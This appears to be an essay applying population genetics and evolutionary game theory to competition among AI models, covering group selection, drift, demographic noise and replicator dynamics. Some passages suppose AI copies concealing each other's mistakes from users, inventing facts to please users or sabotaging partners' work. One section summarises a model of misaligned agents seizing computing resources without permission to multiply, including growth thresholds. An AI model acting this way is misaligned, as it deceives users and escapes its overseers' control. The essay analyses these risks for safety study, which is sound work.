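A trait can also help a group while harming the individual that has it. In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model of this conflict. The model has m groups, each with at most n members. A cooperator gives up an amount c to provide a benefit b, which the other members of its group share, and a defector does neither. One individual reproduces at a time, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the offspring stays in its parent's group. When a group grows beyond n members, usually one of them dies, but occasionally the group splits in two and another group, chosen at random, disappears.

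Defectors do better than cooperators within a group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often. If splits are rare, each group consists of a single type by the time it splits. A single cooperator's descendants must therefore take over twice, first their own group and then the population of groups. Within the group, they are at a disadvantage of about c in a contest among n individuals. Between groups, they have an advantage of b − c in a contest among m groups. For weak selection, these effects grow in proportion to the number of contestants, so selection favours the cooperator's takeover if m(b − c) is larger than nc, or

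b/c > 1 + n/m.

Cooperation is harder when groups are larger and easier when there are more of them. With ten groups of at most twenty members, the benefit of cooperating must be more than three times its cost.

Suppose an AI model tends to admit its mistakes. Users rate a copy lower when it does so, which is the cost, but the company's reputation for honesty brings its other copies more customers, which is the benefit. With n = 200,000 and m = 5, the simple condition is that selection would favour this honesty only if the benefit were more than 1 + n/m = 40,001 times the cost. This ratio is too low because the simple condition assumes many groups. For a small number of groups, the last term is n/(m − 2), which raises the required ratio to about 66,668.

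Each of the five developers runs copies with identical weights, so honesty does not become rarer when one honest copy loses its user. When a company releases a new model with the trait, honesty goes from none of its copies to all of them without spreading from one copy to the next. The calculation that honesty would not survive at a large AI company does not apply here, because it assumes that one honest copy competes with 199,999 dishonest ones for a place on the company's servers.

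There is therefore no competition within the group, only between companies. Selection favours the honest model whenever the benefit to the company as a whole exceeds the cost, so b/c only has to be above 1. Analysing the case as kin selection, in which helping spreads because relatives receive the help, would give the same answer, since copies of one model are as closely related as possible.

Selection between companies favours honesty only if honesty wins customers. It favours any trait that benefits a company's copies as a group, which could include a tendency to conceal each other's mistakes from users.

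### Competition inside a company

Many developers run more than one model, however. A company may try several versions on different groups of users and keep the one with the highest ratings. It may adapt a model for particular customers, or sell a cheap product line and an expensive one that share the same chips. In all these cases, variants with different weights compete within a single company.

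In that case, n should be the number of competing variants. If each of the five companies tests ten versions at a time, with 20,000 copies of each, the ratio of benefit to cost must be above 4.3. With two versions, it must be above 1.7. These thresholds are far below 66,668, but a model that admits its mistakes might well fail to meet them, because its lower ratings count against it in the next test, while a reputation for honesty may take years to attract customers.

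Traulsen and Nowak's assumption that groups rarely split fits this situation quite well. A company can test two versions against each other in days, and can run many such tests before its market position changes. Competition within the company may therefore remove the honest version before competition between companies can reward it. Developers can prevent this because they choose the criteria. A company that suspects its users reward flattery can reject the flattering version even if it wins the test, which no group in Traulsen and Nowak's model can do.

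Some variants within a company don't compete with each other, though. A model adapted for hospitals and one adapted for law firms have different customers, so each product line could be its own deme within the company's larger deme. Whitlock and McCauley recommend calculating separate F-statistics for each level of such a hierarchy, because ignoring the hierarchy can make estimates of migration badly wrong.

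F_ST also shows how much variation selection can act on at each level, because it is the fraction of a trait's variation that lies between groups. If every company runs one model, F_ST is 1, and there is no variation within companies for selection to act on. If instead the trait is present in 90% of the copies at one company, 80% at another and 10% at each of the other three, F_ST is 0.57. The remaining 43% of the variation is within companies, where internal tests can act on it. Calculating F_ST for real traits would require companies to disclose which versions they run and how many copies of each, including versions that they only test.

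## Copy numbers that rise and fall with demand

The population models so far have either held the number of individuals constant or let it change for outside reasons. For AI, the number of copies can also depend on the traits of the AI models themselves. A model that people trust may attract new customers, which adds copies without taking any from its rivals. Game theorists have studied populations like this, in which payoffs affect both the share of each type and the size of the whole population.

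### When payoffs set the size of the population

Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015), in *Stochastic game dynamics under demographic fluctuations*, modelled two types, X and Y, whose members reproduce and die at constant rates. Individuals also compete in pairs, and the loser dies. An X gets payoff a against another X and b against a Y, while a Y gets c against an X and d against another Y. An individual with payoff a dies from competition at a rate proportional to 1/(aM), where M sets the scale of the population. A higher payoff therefore lowers an individual's death rate without changing its birth rate.

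A small population grows because contests are rare. As it grows, contests become more frequent, until deaths balance births. If r is the birth rate minus the death rate, a population of X alone levels off at about aMr individuals and a population of Y alone at about dMr. In a model with fixed N, both populations would be the same size, however badly one type did.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a task that is worth 1.5 to each of two individuals and has a total cost of 1. Two cooperators share the cost and each get a = 1. If only one cooperates, the cooperator bears the whole cost and gets b = 0.5, while the defector gets c = 1.5. Two defectors each get d = 0.05. With M = 2,000 and r = 0.5, a population of only cooperators has about 1,000 individuals, and one of only defectors has about 50. When the two types coexist, there are about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors.

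For the same payoffs, the replicator equation predicts that only 47% will cooperate. A fixed population of 982 would contain about 517 defectors. Chance would hardly ever eliminate that many, but it can easily eliminate 18, after which the cooperators return to about 1,000.

Every population in this model eventually dies out, because a long enough run of bad luck can eliminate any finite number of individuals. But the expected time to extinction rises steeply with population size, so a population of cooperators, being larger, lasts much longer than one of defectors. Even so, if individuals do better by defecting whatever the others do, defectors tend to displace cooperators and leave a smaller, more vulnerable population. An AI counterpart to defecting might be a habit of inventing facts to please users, if it wins customers from more careful models but drives some people away from AI altogether.

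### Noise that reverses selection

Chance can also favour a type that selection opposes. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, modelled organisms such as yeast, in which some individuals produce an enzyme that helps all their neighbours to feed. Production lowers a producer's birth rate by a fraction ε, so in an infinite population non-producers always take over. But producers are better fed as a group, so the same environment supports more producers than non-producers.

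Suppose an environment can support 200 producers or 100 non-producers, and producing does not lower a producer's fitness. Each type's chance of taking over then equals its starting share. A single producer that arrives among 100 non-producers has a chance of about 1%, while a single non-producer that arrives among 200 producers has a chance of about 0.5%. The lone producer is about twice as likely to take over because a newcomer makes up a larger share of a smaller population.

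If production has a cost, this advantage competes with ordinary selection. Let N_x and N_y be the sizes of the producer and non-producer populations when the cost is zero. In these terms, the condition that Constable and colleagues derive for producers to remain the better invaders is

ε < ln(N_x/N_y)/N_y.

In the example, the limit is about 0.7%. With two million producers or one million non-producers, it would be 0.00007%, so the reversal matters only in small populations.

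The reversal also depends on comparing the types as rare newcomers. If both types start with equal numbers, the one with the higher birth rate has the better chance, regardless of its effect on population size. *Population Genetics with Fluctuating Population Sizes* (2016) reports a similar bias in another model of competition, in which a species at a disadvantage in a sparse population gains an advantage near the equilibrium size. In *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, McLeod and Day (2019) report that noise always favours altruism if the altruistic act changes the recipient's death rate. If the act changes the birth rate, noise can favour altruism or select against it, depending on how fast the population turns over relative to its size.

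Dividing a population into many small patches makes reversal easier. Patches of producers are harder to invade and send out more migrants. When migration is very rare and the enzyme stays within its patch, the largest reproductive disadvantage that producers can overcome doubles and depends on the size of a patch instead of the whole population. Constable and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which non-producing yeast made up 1% of the cells on a plate. The non-producers failed to spread and were undetectable after about 800 generations. The result agrees with the theory, but spatial structure can also protect cooperators by keeping them close to their relatives.

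This effect would be negligible among a million AI copies with independent fates, but it could be large among a few lineages. If public trust allowed eight honest lineages to survive but only four dishonest ones, an honest newcomer joining the four dishonest lineages would start as one lineage in five, while a dishonest newcomer joining the eight honest lineages would start as one in nine. The formula for ε assumes large populations, so it would be unreliable here, but the difference in starting shares does not depend on that assumption.

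### Growth from a few founders

Cooperation can also increase for a while across a group of growing populations, even though the share of cooperators falls within each one. Suppose that one colony starts with three cooperators and one defector, and another with one cooperator and three defectors, so cooperators are half of the total. Because cooperation speeds up growth, the first colony grows to 100 and the second only to 20. Even if the cooperators' shares fall to 70% and 20%, there are now 74 cooperators among 120 individuals, or 62%.

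Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*, found this effect when they simulated 10,000 populations per setting. Chance made some populations more cooperative in their first generation, and those populations then grew faster. For large founding groups, the share of cooperators across all populations rises at first if

sN₀ < p/(1 + p·x₀),

approximately, where s is the strength of selection, N₀ the number of founders, x₀ the cooperators' starting share, and p the extra growth that cooperation brings. With their values of s = 0.05, p = 10 and x₀ = 0.5, the limit is about 33 founders.

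The rise is temporary because defectors keep gaining within every population. *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics* (2011) finds it lasts longer with fewer founders. Melbinger and colleagues suggest the rise might be enough to sustain cooperation in bacteria that repeatedly disperse and found new colonies.

In an AI version, the founders would be different models, because expanding one model from four copies to four thousand creates no variation. If many new companies each started with a few variants, the companies whose variants happened to work well together might grow faster and supply more of the later market.

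Growth can also change which type has the advantage. *Evolutionary dynamics in populations with fluctuating size* (2019) gives each type separate selection coefficients for equilibrium, growth and decline, and shows that a type favoured at equilibrium can be at a disadvantage overall. Customers may choose whichever AI model has spare capacity when demand surges, and the cheapest one when demand slumps.

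### Why a crash in copies removes no weights

In Mobilia (2026), *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments*, two strains of microbe compete while their environment switches at random between feast and famine. Suppose the environment supports 450 individuals in a feast and 50 in a famine, and each condition holds half of the time. The slower-growing strain has a 2% disadvantage and starts as half of the population.

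| Environment | Chance that the slower strain takes over |
|---|---|
| Constant capacity of 250, the ordinary mean | 0.07 |
| Switches much faster than selection acts | 0.29 |
| Switches much more slowly than selection acts | 0.19 |

With fast switching, the population behaves as if its capacity were constant at 90, the harmonic mean of 50 and 450. With slow switching, one strain usually takes over before the environment changes, so a strain's chance of taking over is the average of its chances at 50 and at 450. Gradual change reduces the effect of periods of low capacity. If the environment also spends a third of its time in a middle state with a capacity of 250, the harmonic mean rises to 114.

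The number of AI copies can fluctuate far more than this. A provider with enough idle chips could multiply a model's copies a thousandfold within hours and switch them off just as quickly. In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) describes instances as transient workers and treats the lineage that deploys them as the part that persists.

Suppose four models together run a million copies by day and a thousand by night. If the copies were bacteria, the harmonic mean would give an Ne of about 2,000. A model with a 40% share would typically gain or lose about 1.5 percentage points in each nightly drop, and the change would last, because the next day's bacteria would all descend from the survivors.

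Each morning, the provider starts as many new copies as demand requires, and it starts them from the stored weights, not from the copies that survived the night. If by chance no copy of one model ran overnight, that model would still return with its usual share. The overnight crash therefore removes no heritable variation in the weights and causes no lasting drift, so the harmonic-mean rule fails when instances are counted as the individuals. The daily peak does not raise Ne either, because a million copies of four models still contain only four sets of weights.

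A crash in copy numbers does matter if copies keep something that the stored weights lack, such as habits recorded in their memories. It also matters if it changes what people do with the weights. A developer that loses most of its customers may stop training successors, which affects the whole lineage however many copies were running at the time.

### Seed banks and retired models

Plants have a form of storage too. Many seeds lie dormant in the soil for years, so a meadow can recover types that no flowering plant carried in the previous summer. Waples (2006), in *Seed Banks, Salmon, and Sleeping Genes*, gives an approximation by Leonard Nunney for the effective size of an annual plant with a seed bank:

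Ne ≈ Ñ + (T − 1)·N̄,

where Ñ is the harmonic mean of the yearly numbers of flowering plants, N̄ their ordinary mean, and T the average age of parents in years. Suppose that 1,000 plants flower in good years and 10 in bad years, and that the two alternate. The harmonic mean is about 20 and the ordinary mean 505. If every seed germinates the next year, T is 1 and Ne is 20. If T is 4, Ne rises to about 1,535 per generation.

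This result assumes that every plant leaves the same number of seeds, so good years fill most of the seed bank. Waples shows that if each year contributes equally to the next generation, however few plants flower, Ne is T times the harmonic mean, or about 79 here. The ten plants of a bad year have as many descendants as the thousand of a good one. The same could happen if developers had only a few suitable base models in one year but built as many derivatives as usual. Keeping older weights would help only if developers also used them.

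Seed banks preserve diversity by slowing drift. In *Evolution with a seed bank* (Shoemaker and Lennon, 2018), a population with N active and M dormant individuals has 1 + M/N times the diversity of the active population alone, if individuals can stay dormant for long enough. With ten dormant individuals for each active one, diversity would be eleven times as high.

Short dormancy raises Ne but leaves the shape of the family tree unchanged, which *Principles of seed banks* (2020) calls a "stretched" coalescent. Once dormancy typically lasts about as many generations as there are active individuals, the tree takes a different form, which *A new coalescent for seed-bank models* (2014) derives. Shoemaker and Lennon calculate that a population of a billion *E. coli*, a tenth of them active, would take more than 400,000 years to reach this state. With four active AI models, four cycles of dormancy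 might be enough, or about a year at three months per cycle. The theory assumes large populations, but this suggests that a larger Ne may not fully describe the effect of stored weights.

Developers sometimes go back to older weights, as Cursor did when it made Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5. But stored weights keep harmful traits as well as useful ones, and developers may build on a deceptive model's public weights after its maker has withdrawn it.

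A retired model is effectively extinct when nobody will ever run its weights or build on them again, and no other model has inherited its traits. Deleting every copy of the weights guarantees that nobody will use them again, but neglect can have the same effect. Shoemaker and Lennon similarly argue that dormancy only delays extinction for microbes deep beneath the sea floor if conditions there never improve enough for them to reproduce.

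The chance of revival probably declines as a model becomes outdated. If it is 10% in the first cycle after retirement and halves in every later cycle, the model has about a 19% chance of ever being revived. About four in five retirements would then be extinctions, even though the weights still exist. If the chance stayed at 10% per cycle, revival would eventually be certain.

### A threshold for growth

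Running copies matter more when they influence how many others join them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider a population of misaligned agents that obtain computing resources without permission and use them to add more agents. They ask when such a population would grow. In each interval of length τ, the agents make one joint attempt. With probability p(N) it succeeds and adds an average of κ agents for each existing one, and in any case a fraction μ of the agents is lost. The expected number of agents follows

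τ·dN/dt = N[κ·p(N) − μ].

If agents work alone, the chance of success does not depend on N, and small and large populations grow or shrink at the same percentage rate. If agents collaborate, a larger group is more likely to succeed. The population then shrinks when it is below a certain size and grows when it is above it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. The threshold is the size at which p(N) equals μ/κ, so it exists only if κ is larger than μ.

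Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure is multiplied by 2^(−β) whenever the population doubles. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20%, and β is 0.035. Growth therefore requires about 463 agents, so a test with 16 would wrongly suggest that the model was safe at any scale. Doubling β lowers this threshold to 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400.

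Correlation between copies could raise the threshold or make it unreachable. Crawley and Tanaka assume that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents, which requires the agents to explore mostly different possibilities. If useful work instead grew only as fast as the effective sample size, no population in the example could reach the threshold with a correlation above about 0.002. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because agents can divide up a task on purpose.

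Joint attempts also make all the agents succeed or fail together, and an equation for the expected number doesn't capture this effect. Suppose that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, so that a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. The expected number grows if there are more than 463 agents, but a typical population shrinks unless there are more than about 7,800, because growth over many intervals depends on the geometric mean of these multipliers. The two thresholds are closer together if each success adds only a small fraction to the population.

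Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that current systems are near a threshold. The model leaves out scarcity of computing power and assumes that larger populations are no easier to detect. They recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled settings and measuring how success changes. OpenAI's published multi-agent results on security-related tasks stop at 16 agents, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 it has run at once.

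### Computing power as a carrying capacity

Models with constant N fit AI best when chips are scarce. If every chip is busy, one model can gain copies only if another loses some, as in the Moran process. Computing power stays constant, but the number of copies can change because one large copy may replace several small ones. Lo and Zhao's unit is therefore a better measure of size here than the number of copies. Vallier similarly assumes that lineages compete for limited capacity, which shifts towards those that earn more from it.

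One model can gain copies without displacing others when demand falls at night and chips are idle. Over several years, revenue also pays for more chips. A constant N would be a poor assumption with growth as fast as OpenAI's, which was more than ninefold in two years.

Constant-N models can still be right about selection when the total population grows. In the equations of Melbinger and colleagues, if growth does not depend on the mix of types, each type's share follows the same path as in a population of constant size, apart from chance. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, studied a case in which payoffs depend on population size. Around a stable equilibrium, the variance in each type's numbers was proportional to the carrying capacity. A capacity a hundred times as large therefore makes typical fluctuations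 ten times as large in absolute numbers but a tenth as large relative to the population.

The constant-N models mispredict selection when the mix of types affects the total number of copies. Suppose 1,000 copies are using all the chips, and a more honest model would attract enough new customers for 1,200. Until someone buys more chips, the total stays at 1,000, and honesty spreads only if the honest model takes capacity from its rivals. It may do so if the new customers pay more, but if they pay the same as everyone else, providers have no reason to give it more chips, and cooperators lose the advantage they get from supporting a larger population.

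## From chance to the replicator equation, and when the infinite-population result misleads

Neither Lo and Zhao's model of aligned lineages nor the replicator equation includes drift. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived the replicator equation from a population of N individuals that copy each other partly at random. Their derivation shows the drift that the equation leaves out and how fast that drift shrinks as N grows.

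### From single steps to an equation

Suppose two types, A and B, play a game in pairs. An A earns a against another A and b against a B, while a B earns c against an A and d against another B. If i of the N individuals are As and nobody plays against itself, the average payoffs are

π_A = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1) and π_B = [ci + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1).

In each step, one randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of another. It copies the other's type with probability 1/2 if their payoffs are equal, and with a higher or lower probability if the other earns more or less. The number of As rises by one only if a B happens to compare itself with an A and copies it. With x = i/N, the probabilities that the number rises or falls are

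T+ = x(1 − x)[1/2 + (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ] and
T− = x(1 − x)[1/2 − (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ],

where Δ is the largest possible difference in payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection.

A generation is N steps, and each step changes x by 1/N at most. Over one generation, x therefore changes by T+ − T− on average, with a variance of about (T+ + T−)/N. For large N this gives

dx/dt = (T+ − T−) + √((T+ + T−)/N) · ξ,

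where ξ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 per generation. The first term works out as (w/Δ)·x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B). Since (1 − x)(π_A − π_B) is the payoff of an A minus the population average, this is the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets its speed. The second term vanishes as N goes to infinity.

Physicists call T+ − T− the drift term, whereas biologists use "drift" for the noise. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out this source of confusion in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. T+ and T− add up to x(1 − x), so the noise has variance x(1 − x)/N, as in a Wright–Fisher population of size N.

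Suppose A has half of the population and a 10% advantage. Selection raises its share by 2.5 percentage points in a generation. Noise typically moves the share by 0.05 points if N is a million, but by 25 points if N is four. Noise shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many individuals.

Traulsen and colleagues checked the result by simulating a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defectors always earn more than cooperators. Both the variance between runs and the gap between the average run and the equation shrank in proportion to 1/N. They also showed that the Moran process leads to a slightly different equation, which divides by average fitness. In a single population, this division changes the speed of evolution but not the outcome. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends the derivation to any number of types and to mutation.

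### Why the guarantee runs out

*Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (Morandotti and Orlando, 2025) proves that the shares of types in a Moran process approach the solution of the replicator equation as the population size N grows. The proof allows selection to weaken as N grows, but only more slowly than 1/N. If selection weakened as fast as 1/N, it would not become strong relative to the noise, and some noise would remain in the limit.

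The theorem covers a fixed period, from time 0 to T. T can be a thousand generations or a million, but we have to choose it first and then make N large enough. No finite N works for all time, because a finite population that gains no new types always ends up with only one type.

The order of the two limits therefore matters. Suppose the equation predicts that two types coexist. If N goes to infinity first, they coexist forever, but if time goes to infinity first, one of them disappears, however large N is. So a long-run result for the replicator equation may be useless for predicting what any real population does in the long run.

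### Coexistence among five and among a thousand

The Hawk–Dove game shows how long coexistence lasts at different population sizes. In this example, AI agents negotiate for their users, and hawks insist on their terms while doves give way. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 4 and the dove earns 2. Two doves earn 3 each, and two hawks earn 1 each because they often fail to agree. The rarer type does better, so the replicator equation predicts a stable population of half hawks and half doves.

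Traulsen and Hauert give an exact formula for the average time until a Moran process loses one of its types. The table applies it to this game, with fitness equal to payoff. Each population starts with equal numbers of each type, except the population of five, which starts with two hawks. The figures for populations of 100 and 1,000 are approximations.

| Population size N | Generations until one type is lost, no selection | Generations until one type is lost, Hawk–Dove game |
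|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 13 | 29 |
| 100 | 69 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 10^35 |

In a population of five, selection for coexistence hardly delays the loss. In large populations, every nine additional individuals roughly double the time until the loss, so with a thousand individuals it would take far longer than the age of the universe, and the replicator equation is right for every practical purpose.

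This exponential growth with N is typical of games with stable coexistence, as *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) also reports. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) found that the time a Hawk–Dove population stays near its equilibrium also grows exponentially. If one type is always better, or if each type does best when it is common, the population becomes uniform much sooner. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculate that in both cases the number of generations a successful newcomer needs to take over grows only with the logarithm of N.

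Traulsen and Hauert note that the time to fixation in coexistence games varies very widely around its average, so a population with an average of 29 generations in the table could easily lose a type within ten.

### The argument against replicator results for AI

Critics of replicator results for AI can argue that a stable mixture in the equation, such as half hawks and half doves, is no evidence that both types will survive in the market. Their reasoning would be that AI markets contain few independent units, that chance in such a small population moves the shares of types by an amount of order 1/√Ne in every cycle, and that a population with this noise eventually loses a type, even where the equation predicts coexistence.

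The premise about noise follows from the derivation above, but the premise about few units is empirical and depends on how closely the fates of copies are tied. In the invented market of eight lineages and a million copies, Ne was 3.9 with a correlation of 1 and 43 with a correlation of 0.09. The Moran process has an Ne of about N/2, so these values correspond to an N of about 8 and 86. Hawks and doves would coexist for only a few cycles in the first case but for thousands in the second, where the replicator equation would be a good approximation for decades. With a correlation of 0.01, the objection would hardly matter in this game.

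That example assumes strong selection. If the game affected reproduction only a tenth as much, the population would need to be roughly ten times as large to protect coexistence equally well.

The premise about eventual loss holds only if lost types never return. But developers can train a new yielding agent, or revive an old one from stored weights, when they notice that every competitor insists. This works like mutation, so no loss is final, although the market might still spend many cycles with one type. The argument is therefore strongest for traits that developers would not deliberately restore, such as a useful kind of caution that nobody noticed until it was gone.

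The argument is also weaker when the equation predicts that one type will win. A finite population then usually reaches that result, provided that selection outweighs chance and the better type starts with more than a few individuals.

### Three types in a cycle

Coexistence can be more fragile when each of three types beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, customers might leave a cheap model for a persuasive one, the persuasive model for a fact-checking one, and the fact-checking model for the cheap one because it costs less. Each type does better as the type it beats becomes more common.

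Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, studied a rock-paper-scissors game with a payoff of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −s for a loss. In an infinite population, the shares of the three types spiral inwards to a third each if s is below 1, cycle forever if s is exactly 1, and spiral outwards if s is above 1.

In a finite population, noise adds an outward push. Claussen and Traulsen measured the distance from equal shares by H = −xyz, where x, y and z are the shares of the three types. H is lowest when the shares are equal and rises to zero when a type disappears. Under the copying rule described above, but with w multiplying the payoff difference directly, the average change in H per step is approximately

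1/(20N²) − w(1 − s)/(420N).

The first term comes from noise and the second from selection. They balance at a critical population size of

N_c = 21 / (w(1 − s)).

Below this size, N_c, the shares move outwards on average, whereas the replicator equation has them moving inwards. With w = 0.45 and s = 0.8, N_c is about 233. For a simplified Moran process, N_c is 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), or about 469. Even if losing carries no penalty (s = 0) and w is 1, the first formula gives 21, well above the number of lineages in the invented market. Above N_c, a type still disappears eventually, but the shares move towards coexistence on average.

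Claussen and Traulsen applied their method to a lizard species whose males follow three strategies. Orange-throated males defend large territories with several females, yellow-striped males sneak into those territories, and blue-throated males guard a single female against sneakers. Using payoffs from earlier research on these lizards, Claussen and Traulsen found a critical population size of about 20 under the strongest selection they considered.

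If s is 1, the replicator equation cycles forever, but any finite population eventually loses a type. The average time until this happens grows only in proportion to N, so a population of 1,000 keeps all three types about ten times as long as one of 100. In *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a simulated population of 200 starts at the point of coexistence and spirals erratically away from it.

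Traulsen and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a game between populations of males and females that respond to each other's strategies in a cycle. The mixture of strategies is stable under the Moran process only above a critical population size, and under the copying rule it is unstable at every finite size.

### When population size changes the direction of selection

A small N makes chance stronger. It can also change which type earns more, even without chance, because individuals do not play against themselves.

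In a donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. Suppose k of N lineages cooperate and each lineage meets the others equally often. A defector has k cooperators among its N − 1 possible partners, whereas a cooperator has only k − 1, because it can't be its own partner. Defectors therefore earn more than cooperators by

c + b/(N − 1).

With b = 3 and c = 1, defectors lead cooperators by 2 among four lineages but by only 1 in an infinite population. The lead is larger among four lineages because the benefits a cooperator provides go to its few rivals.

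The result changes if copies also meet copies of their own lineage. If four equally large lineages meet at random, a quarter of a copy's partners come from its own lineage, and the lead over cooperators falls to 1. If copies met their own lineage in half of all encounters, the lead would be zero, and if they did so in more than half, cooperators would earn more.

Ne is therefore the wrong number to use in the term b/(N − 1), which depends on who meets whom and not on the strength of chance. A market of four lineages might have a very large Ne because millions of customers choose independently, but defectors still have a lead of 2 if copies meet only copies of other lineages.

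Harmful behaviour that is disadvantageous in a large population can be advantageous in a small one. Suppose a lineage's agents lose 1 unit of payoff whenever they sabotage their partner's work, and the partner loses 6. Saboteurs harm everyone else but never themselves, so with N lineages their payoff exceeds that of the others by 6/(N − 1) − 1. They are ahead by 1 with four lineages but behind by 0.99 with a thousand. In general, sabotage is advantageous if the partner loses more than N − 1 times what the saboteur loses, so this incentive is absent from a model with an infinite population. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about "spiteful" strategies, which gain most in the smallest populations.

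They also give an example in which neither type is a pure saboteur. Type A earns 3.1 against another A and 1.02 against a B, while B earns 3 against an A and 1 against another B. In an infinite population A always does better, because it earns slightly more than B against either kind of partner. But when an A meets a B, the B earns almost three times as much. B therefore does better at every mix of types in a population of 21 or fewer, and A does better at every mix in a population of 102 or more. Between these sizes, A does better if it is common enough, and B does better otherwise.

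The Hawk–Dove game above has a milder version of this effect. In a population of N, hawks and doves earn the same when there are N/2 + 1 hawks. With a thousand individuals that is 501, almost exactly half. With five it is 3.5, so selection favours hawks until they are 70% of the population.

### The dispute over finite populations

Long before anyone applied these ideas to AI markets, biologists and computer scientists argued about the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy or mixture of strategies that no rare alternative can displace. Fogel, Fogel and Andrews (1997), in *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies*, objected that the concept assumes an infinite population and average payoffs, neither of which is realistic in nature. Fogel, Andrews and Fogel pursued the objection in *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies in small populations*.

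Ficici and Pollack defended the theory in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*. They describe simulations by Fogel and colleagues of a Hawk–Dove game with a predicted share of 7/12 hawks. The populations started at this share but moved away from it. In one experiment, populations of 60 and 600 kept fluctuating, and a population of 6,000 became all hawks.

Ficici and Pollack blame the selection rule for this failure. In those simulations, copies of the better-scoring half of the population replaced the other half in every generation. Suppose hawks make up 55% of the population. Since this is less than 7/12, they earn more than doves and fill the entire better-scoring half, so the next generation is all hawks. The same would happen in an infinite population, so the experiment doesn't show that a finite population was the cause.

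They then ran their own simulations with reproduction proportional to fitness, using populations of 60 to 900 and 100 runs of 2,000 generations for each size. The average share of hawks was 57.8% in populations of 60 and 58.3% in populations of 900, compared with a prediction of 58.33%. The differences were statistically significant but tiny, and arose because a population recovers more slowly from having too few hawks than from having too many.

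These averages make the theory look more accurate than it would in a single population. A random draw of 60 individuals typically misses the intended share by about six percentage points, and a draw of four misses it by about 25. Ficici and Pollack acknowledge that individual runs were noisy and that one type must eventually take over. Their smallest population was also much larger than the number of lineages in a concentrated AI market.

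They reduced the noise with a sampling method that gives each type its expected number of offspring, rounded up or down. If the expected number of hawks is 35.6, the next generation has 35 or 36. With this method, a population of 61 stayed as close to the prediction as whole numbers allowed. But the method removes most of the chance from reproduction, much as if four developers each replaced their own model every cycle. The result shows that a small population can follow the theory when chance plays little part in reproduction, but not that it will when bankruptcies and withdrawals determine which models have successors.

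Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, worked out when the two kinds of model give the same final outcome. They compared the long-run outcome of the replicator equation with each type's chance of taking over a very large Moran population under weak selection. The outcomes match if one type is always better or if each type does best when it is common. In the second case, the equation has a threshold share above which a type wins, and in a large finite population the type's chance of taking over jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at the same threshold.

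Chalub and Souza study which type eventually takes over when the equation predicts coexistence. In two-player games, as the population size N grows large, both types keep a real chance of taking over only if the predicted mixture is exactly half and half. Otherwise, the type with the larger predicted share almost certainly takes over. If the predicted mixture is 7/12 hawks and hawks have a 1% advantage when rare, Chalub and Souza's formulas give odds in favor of hawks of about 3 to 1 in a population of 1,000 and about a million to one in a population of 10,000.

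This disagreement concerns the final outcome, which may be too far off to matter. Chalub and Souza accept that the replicator equation describes how a large population changes at first, and a population of 10,000 with strong selection could stay near the predicted mixture for longer than anyone will run AI models. Because their results hold only for large populations, they support using the equation for short forecasts when many units have independent fates, but not when Ne is about four.

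## Behaviour that spreads between copies of one model

Some of a running copy's habits come from its memory instead of its weights. The copy can pick them up from other copies' messages or from notes on earlier work, and lose them when the provider clears its memory.

For habits like this, N could reasonably be the number of running copies. N might then be in the thousands even if the market has only four lineages, and an equation for an infinite population might predict the habit's spread quite well.

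### Conventions in the naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of copies affects a convention. In its naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population simultaneously pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, including both players' words and the points. The prompt does not mention a population, so any wider agreement must arise from these paired rounds.

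Each population consisted of copies of a single model, which was GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B or the Qwen model QwQ-32B. The words came in eleven pairs with social meaning, such as "husband" and "wife". Running the models for every choice would have taken too much computation in large populations, so Flint and colleagues simulated the agents. They extracted the model's probability of choosing each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of a memory of up to five rounds, and the simulated agents chose with those probabilities. The preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a check of this method, using Phi-4 with a memory of three rounds. The extracted probabilities differed significantly from the model's actual answers in 4 of 64 memory states, about as many as expected by chance.

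GPT-4o has no initial preference between "White" and "African", but populations of its copies tend to settle on "African", and larger populations do so more reliably.

| Number of copies | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that happens to come up more often in the first few rounds soon fills most memories, and the group settles on it. In a large group, these chance differences average out, and the result depends on how the model responds to its memories. That response can favour one word even if the model starts out neutral.

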